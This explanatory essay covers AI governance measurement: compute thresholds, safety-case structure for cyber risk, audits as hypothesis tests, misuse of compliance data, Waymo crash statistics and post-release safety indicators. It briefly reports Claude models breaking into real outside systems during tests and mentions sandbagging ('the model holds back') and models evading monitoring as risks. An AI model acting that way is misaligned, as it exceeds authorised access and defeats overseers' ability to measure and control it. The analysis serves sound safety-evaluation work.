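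Heim and Koessler suggest using compute as a first filter. This amounts to requiring both triggers, because only models over the compute threshold get the expensive tests. If the filter misses 30% of dangerous models and the tests catch 90% of those they examine, regulators find only 63% of the dangerous models. Better tests could raise this to 70% at most. Lowering the threshold until the filter misses only 5% would raise it to about 86% with the same tests. Regulators could also test a random sample of models under the threshold to estimate how many dangerous ones the filter misses. In the EU, the Commission could then designate any dangerous models it found.

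Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. For the last of these, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. These measures relate more directly to the fear behind the exchange, that AI systems will build their successors without effective human control. They are also new, and companies would be evaluating themselves unless outside evaluators had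 access.

Having several triggers makes it easier to dispute which one counts. If a model's loss is within its limit but its index is over, a company under pressure to compete will find reasons to trust the loss. An agreement can prevent this by stating before training starts that exceeding any one limit requires a review, and by specifying which combination requires a halt.

It also matters when models are measured. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A trigger that applied only at release would not yet have covered the internal model, although a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement also applies only to models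 trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

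## Arguing that a system is acceptable and rechecking the argument in use

A threshold identifies the systems that need closer review. Someone must then decide whether a particular system is acceptable for a particular use, based on many considerations, including test scores, assumptions about users and the strength of safeguards. A *safety case* combines these into one argument that other people can check.

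The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that it was formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also use it for railways, aviation and self-driving cars. It is commonly defined as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers start it early in development and keep revising it until they retire the system.

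### The parts of the argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its case from a few kinds of part. A *claim* is a statement about the world. The top claim is broad, and the lowest ones are specific enough to check. An *argument* explains why the lower claims support the one above, and *evidence* supports the lowest claims directly. An *assumption* is a claim the developer accepts without evidence. A *defeater* is a reason a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

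The arguments mostly take two forms. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, and it works only if the parts cover everything that matters. *Substitution*, which is how proxies enter a safety case, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. The two things must be similar enough for the substitution to work.

The top claim for the hospital alarm might be that it is acceptable on one ward. Decomposition splits this claim into claims about charting, the model and the nurses' response. Substitution then replaces "the model catches 80% of deteriorating patients" with "the model caught 160 of the 200 deteriorating patients whom specialists found in last year's charts". The specialists' review is the evidence. One assumption is that next year's patients will resemble last year's. One defeater is that the ward has begun to take more heart patients,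 whom the model often misses. An assumption register would also list that assumption, but the safety case shows which claims depend on it.

### A template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues provide a template for what they call an *inability* argument, which is that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. A *control* argument would rely on safeguards that stop the model from doing harm, and a *trustworthiness* argument would rely on the model consistently behaving well even though it could do harm.

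The template first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an unknown kind of attack, so for novel attacks the developer has to show that it will monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. With the model's help, this person might find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years' experience could. The developer has to test whether the model helps with at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to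 help with harder ones.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a power grid, so they use *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the puzzles on their own and 18% with the model, while apprentices solve 30%. The model helps non-experts, but it doesn't raise them to the apprentices' level, provided the margin of error around 18% stays below 30%. The developer must then show that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

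Something easier to observe stands in for the real risk at six points:

| Real-world matter | What stands in for it | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Every conventional attack that the model could make easier | A list of the easiest attacks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Breaking into real infrastructure | Capture-the-flag puzzles | Testers choose puzzles that the model does badly on; skills combine in ways that separate scores miss |
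| Enough help to matter to an attacker | The scores of people with known experience | Volunteers lack a real attacker's motives and constraints |
| The ways attackers would use the model | A few test set-ups, with or without human help | Attackers work in some other way |
| The most the model can do | The most the testers got it to do | Attackers have better data or tools; the model holds back |
| Harm from novel attacks | Signs that the developer's monitoring picks up | Harm comes too fast; the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |

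Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest attaching probabilities as a next step. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the six stand-ins and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 74% confident in all six together. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the figure could range from 70% to 95%. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on the top claim because they think it would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver.

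In 2024, inability was the usual argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a similar case, based on developers' own safety frameworks. This argument has since become hard to make for the strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Claude models have also broken into real outside systems during Anthropic's tests, so nobody can argue that those models are unable to hack. Developers of such models have to rely on control and trustworthiness instead. For example, OpenAI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra goes beyond its authorised target measures how the model behaves when it has the opportunity to do harm.

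The break-ins also exposed a gap in the template. Each of its risk models starts with a human attacker, but nobody at Anthropic meant to attack the outside systems. Goemans and colleagues had described threats from AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them to later research.

### Confirmation bias

The developer usually writes the safety case and usually wants to release the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

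The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

A developer can also choose a convenient meaning of "safe". UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, defines a safe product as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to its safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves the definition largely to whoever writes the safety case.

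Leveson's remedy is to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, similarly write *challenge claims*. For instance, they challenge the claim that a company will respond to warnings in time by claiming that its response might come too late to prevent losses, and then look for evidence that it would. The benefit depends on who writes the challenges. A team that wants to release its product can list weak objections and answer them all, which makes the case look stronger than it is. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice of test tasks, since the developer's own evaluators may have a commercial reason to pick tasks that the model fails.

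### An audit as a hypothesis test

Another remedy is to change the presumption an auditor starts with. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor rejects the starting presumption, called the *null hypothesis*, only if the evidence would be very unlikely if it were true.

If the auditor presumes that a system complies with a rule, its owner gains by supplying as little data as possible. A system that fails in 1% of uses has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, and the auditor would then have no grounds to object. If the auditor instead presumes noncompliance, the owner has to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind.

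New York City's rules on hiring software call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify which presumption to test. Cen and Alur point out that a test can give significant evidence against a presumption but never for it. So if auditors presume compliance, an employer with a fair tool will rarely get a significant result, however much data it supplies.

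Suppose a regulator requires a failure rate below 0.1% and presumes that a system doesn't meet this limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, that chance is 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a p of 0.0998%. A system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so a good approximation for any large number of trials is 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If the auditor plans to allow one failure, the 0.1% limit takes about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000.

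The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor could make 3,000 trials by rewording 100 questions 30 times each. If the model treats all the versions of a question alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 and support a limit of about 3%.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose they are all short conversations, but 10% of real conversations are long, and the system fails in 2% of the long ones. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the limit the audit seemed to establish.

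Repeated audits also weaken the result. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing one audit of 3,000 trials, but about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14 such audits.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least *black-box access*, meaning they can send the system any input and see the output. The training data, training method and model design are weaker evidence, because models that share all three can still behave differently. Black-box access is enough to run the 3,000 trials, but it doesn't show what real users ask for, so it can't establish that the trials resemble actual use.

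To check that, the auditor needs a random sample of real inputs with the personal details removed, or at least figures on how often people use each feature and language and how long their conversations last. The auditor must also test the system as people use it, with the same hidden instructions, tools and filters, and confirm that the tested version is the one in service. A new system has no such records before release, so the auditor has to use records from an earlier version or a limited trial, and repeat the comparison once people are using the system.

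### Records kept for another purpose

People without that access often turn to whatever records are public. Companies collect much of this data to monitor a system or comply with a rule. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people judging AI systems already in use repeatedly and wrongly treat such data as a fair comparison between systems.

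Their main example is self-driving cars. For years California required companies testing them on public roads to report their test mileage and *disengagements*, the occasions when the automation stopped driving and a person took over. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies, but it is still tempting to rank companies by them.

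Ranking companies by their disengagements can be misleading. Suppose two companies use identical self-driving software, which disengages once every 500 miles in a city centre and once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs. Each company drives 100,000 miles. The one that does 90% of its testing in the centre reports 181 disengagements, and the one that does 10% of its testing there reports 29. The first company would look about six times worse, and both would have an incentive to test in the suburbs, where they learn least. A company could also improve its figure by telling test drivers to take over later, which would make the tests more dangerous.

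Lin and colleagues describe five ways a record can fail to match the claim people base on it. The event may not represent the property of interest, as when a nervous test driver takes over from a car that was driving well. The record may lack a measure of *exposure*, such as miles driven. The systems may operate in different conditions. Companies may notice and classify events differently. Finally, whoever has the best data may have a stake in the result.

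Federal crash reports illustrate several of these problems. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tried to use them to compare driverless cars with people. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Only Waymo published its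 driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies.

Lin and colleagues propose writing an *evaluation contract* before anyone interprets such data. It starts with the claim someone wants to make, then states which outcome would support it, the exposure, the conditions, how the data came about and who can check them. They recommend planning this before launch, because a company that never recorded its exposure may be unable to reconstruct it later.

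### From disengagements to crashes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is far enough to count injuries directly instead of relying on disengagements. Waymo publishes this comparison with human drivers:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
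|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

The size of the reduction in crashes depends heavily on the benchmark, which Waymo builds from police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where its cars operate. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. These choices matter because crash rates vary widely from place to place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be a 90% reduction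 against the San Francisco figure but only 66% against the Phoenix one.

Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The true share of unreported crashes in these cities may differ from the national estimate, but most of the reduction remains even without the correction.

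Gizmodo also notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research, and that the cars drove mostly on city streets, while about a quarter of human driving is on highways. Waymo replies that its papers were peer reviewed and that outsiders can download the raw data. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is still fair for city streets, but it provides no evidence about freeways.

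The IIHS study gives some independent support. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had a 4% increase based on a small sample. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies used different outcomes, periods and benchmarks, so the San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, but the gap between them shows how much such choices can matter in a single city.

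Deaths are harder to judge. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. If the analysis allows for one death, the distance rises to about 395 million miles. Death rates in cities differ from the national average, so a city fleet could need more or fewer miles.

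In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to judging automated vehicles only by whether they are safer overall than human drivers. A lower injury total can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. If a fleet halved injuries to passengers but doubled injuries to people in wheelchairs, the total would probably fall, because far more passengers than wheelchair users get hurt. Waymo partly addresses this by publishing separate figures, which show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. These groups are still broad enough that their figures could hide an increase in injuries to a smaller group, such as wheelchair users.

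Outcomes are much better evidence than disengagements, but they are available only after the cars have been on the road for years. Waymo therefore still uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for release. It also states that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself mean "safe enough".

### Indicators tied to claims

A safety case can prove false after release, for example because the surroundings change or its writers missed something. UL 4600 requires companies to watch for this with *safety performance indicators*. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. A measure of how smoothly a car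 takes corners is useful to the company but isn't a safety performance indicator unless a claim about safety depends on it.

For a driverless car, the indicators might include these (the thresholds are invented):

| Claim | Metric and threshold | What a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cars ahead brake at 8 m/s² or less | At most one harder stop per million km | The car's safe following distance rests on a false assumption |
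| The cameras see nearly all pedestrians | They miss at most 1% of the pedestrians that other sensors find | The cameras work less well on the road than they did in tests |
| The car pulls over in heavy rain | At most one late stop per 1,000 storms | The car does not reliably notice when it leaves its operational design domain |
| The car is rarely in crashes that injure people | At most one injury crash per two million km | The overall claim is false, but the cause is unknown |

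Injury crashes are a *lagging* indicator, because they reveal a problem after it has hurt someone. The other indicators in the table are *leading* indicators, which can reveal a failed assumption while spare margin elsewhere still prevents harm. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone.

For rare events, only the record of the whole fleet is informative. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. One incident in a fleet's first 20 million km could easily be bad luck, since a fleet that exactly met the limit would have an 18% chance of at least one by then. It would have less than a 2% chance of two or more, so a second incident within that distance would be good evidence that the safety case's claim is false.

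In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use measurements from operation to update the risk estimate in the safety case, rather than only to give a pass or fail. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a breach shows a claim is false, but that a claim can also be false without any breach. They propose further indicators to check the existing ones. One of these tracks losses that occur while every lower-level indicator is within its limit. If a car injures someone and none of the leading indicators in the table gave any warning, the company was measuring the wrong things or had set its thresholds too loosely.

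### Changing data and late outcomes

*Data drift* is a change over time in the inputs that a system receives. For example, if a hospital buys a new blood analyser that gives slightly higher readings, the share of patients who set off the ward alarm might rise from 6% to 9%. Staff can notice this within days by comparing each week's readings and alarm rate with those from the validation study, without knowing which patients were deteriorating.

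The comparison can't show whether the change matters, so the hospital would also need data on patient outcomes. An alarm rate of 9% would be correct if a flu outbreak had made more patients seriously ill. The opposite problem is harder to detect. If a new drug steadied patients' heart rates without curing them, the inputs could look healthier while the patients were in as much danger as before.

Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, argues that a monitor's standard of good behaviour should come from people, not from another model of the same data. If the hospital trained a second model on its old records to check the first, both would probably miss the patients whose deterioration nobody had recorded.

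Outcomes often arrive late. Suppose a hospital sends home 1,000 patients a month whom a model rates as low-risk, and sets its indicator's limit at 15 emergency returns per monthly group within 90 days. On average, 40% of these returns happen in the first 30 days. If eight patients from the latest group have returned by day 30, the count is well under 15, but the group is on course for about 20. The hospital can avoid mistaking a low early count for an acceptable result by comparing each group with earlier groups at the same number of days after discharge.

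Some outcomes are missing when analysts need them. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries, and it marks the severity as unknown if it can't get a report before publishing. Only about three serious-injury crashes are confirmed, so if three of the unknown ones also proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which is still large.

The hospital still needs specialists to review a sample of charts, because waiting for more records won't help where a successful alarm has prevented the outcome.

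When outcomes take too long or are too expensive to measure, an organisation may use another proxy in the meantime. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes having a language model score the advice that AI systems give to professionals such as doctors and lenders. One score measures whether the advice follows the institution's policy, and the other whether evidence supports the reasons given for it. The scores are available at once, and a low one could prompt an expert to recheck the advice. Nobody has yet tested whether the scores predict what happens to the patients or borrowers, so they can't replace the outcomes in a safety case.

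### The American auditor commitments

Outside auditors are about to get a larger role at the biggest American AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. On 3 December, they agreed with the administration's AI task force on deadlines for four of its goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

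Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The reported terms specify who must hire an auditor and by when, but not which claims the auditor will test, what failure rate is acceptable, or whether the auditor or the company has the burden of proof. They also don't specify whether the auditor will see records of real use and unreleased models, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, or what happens after a bad finding. "Monitor model safety" could mean running thousands of trials on a random sample of real requests, or reading the company's own test reports once a year.

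The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Cen and Alur distinguish these external auditors from third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom the audited company does not hire. An external auditor can get access that a journalist would not, but it also has an incentive to keep the company as a client. The control standards due in January could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the minimum access and the form of the report before the first audits begin.
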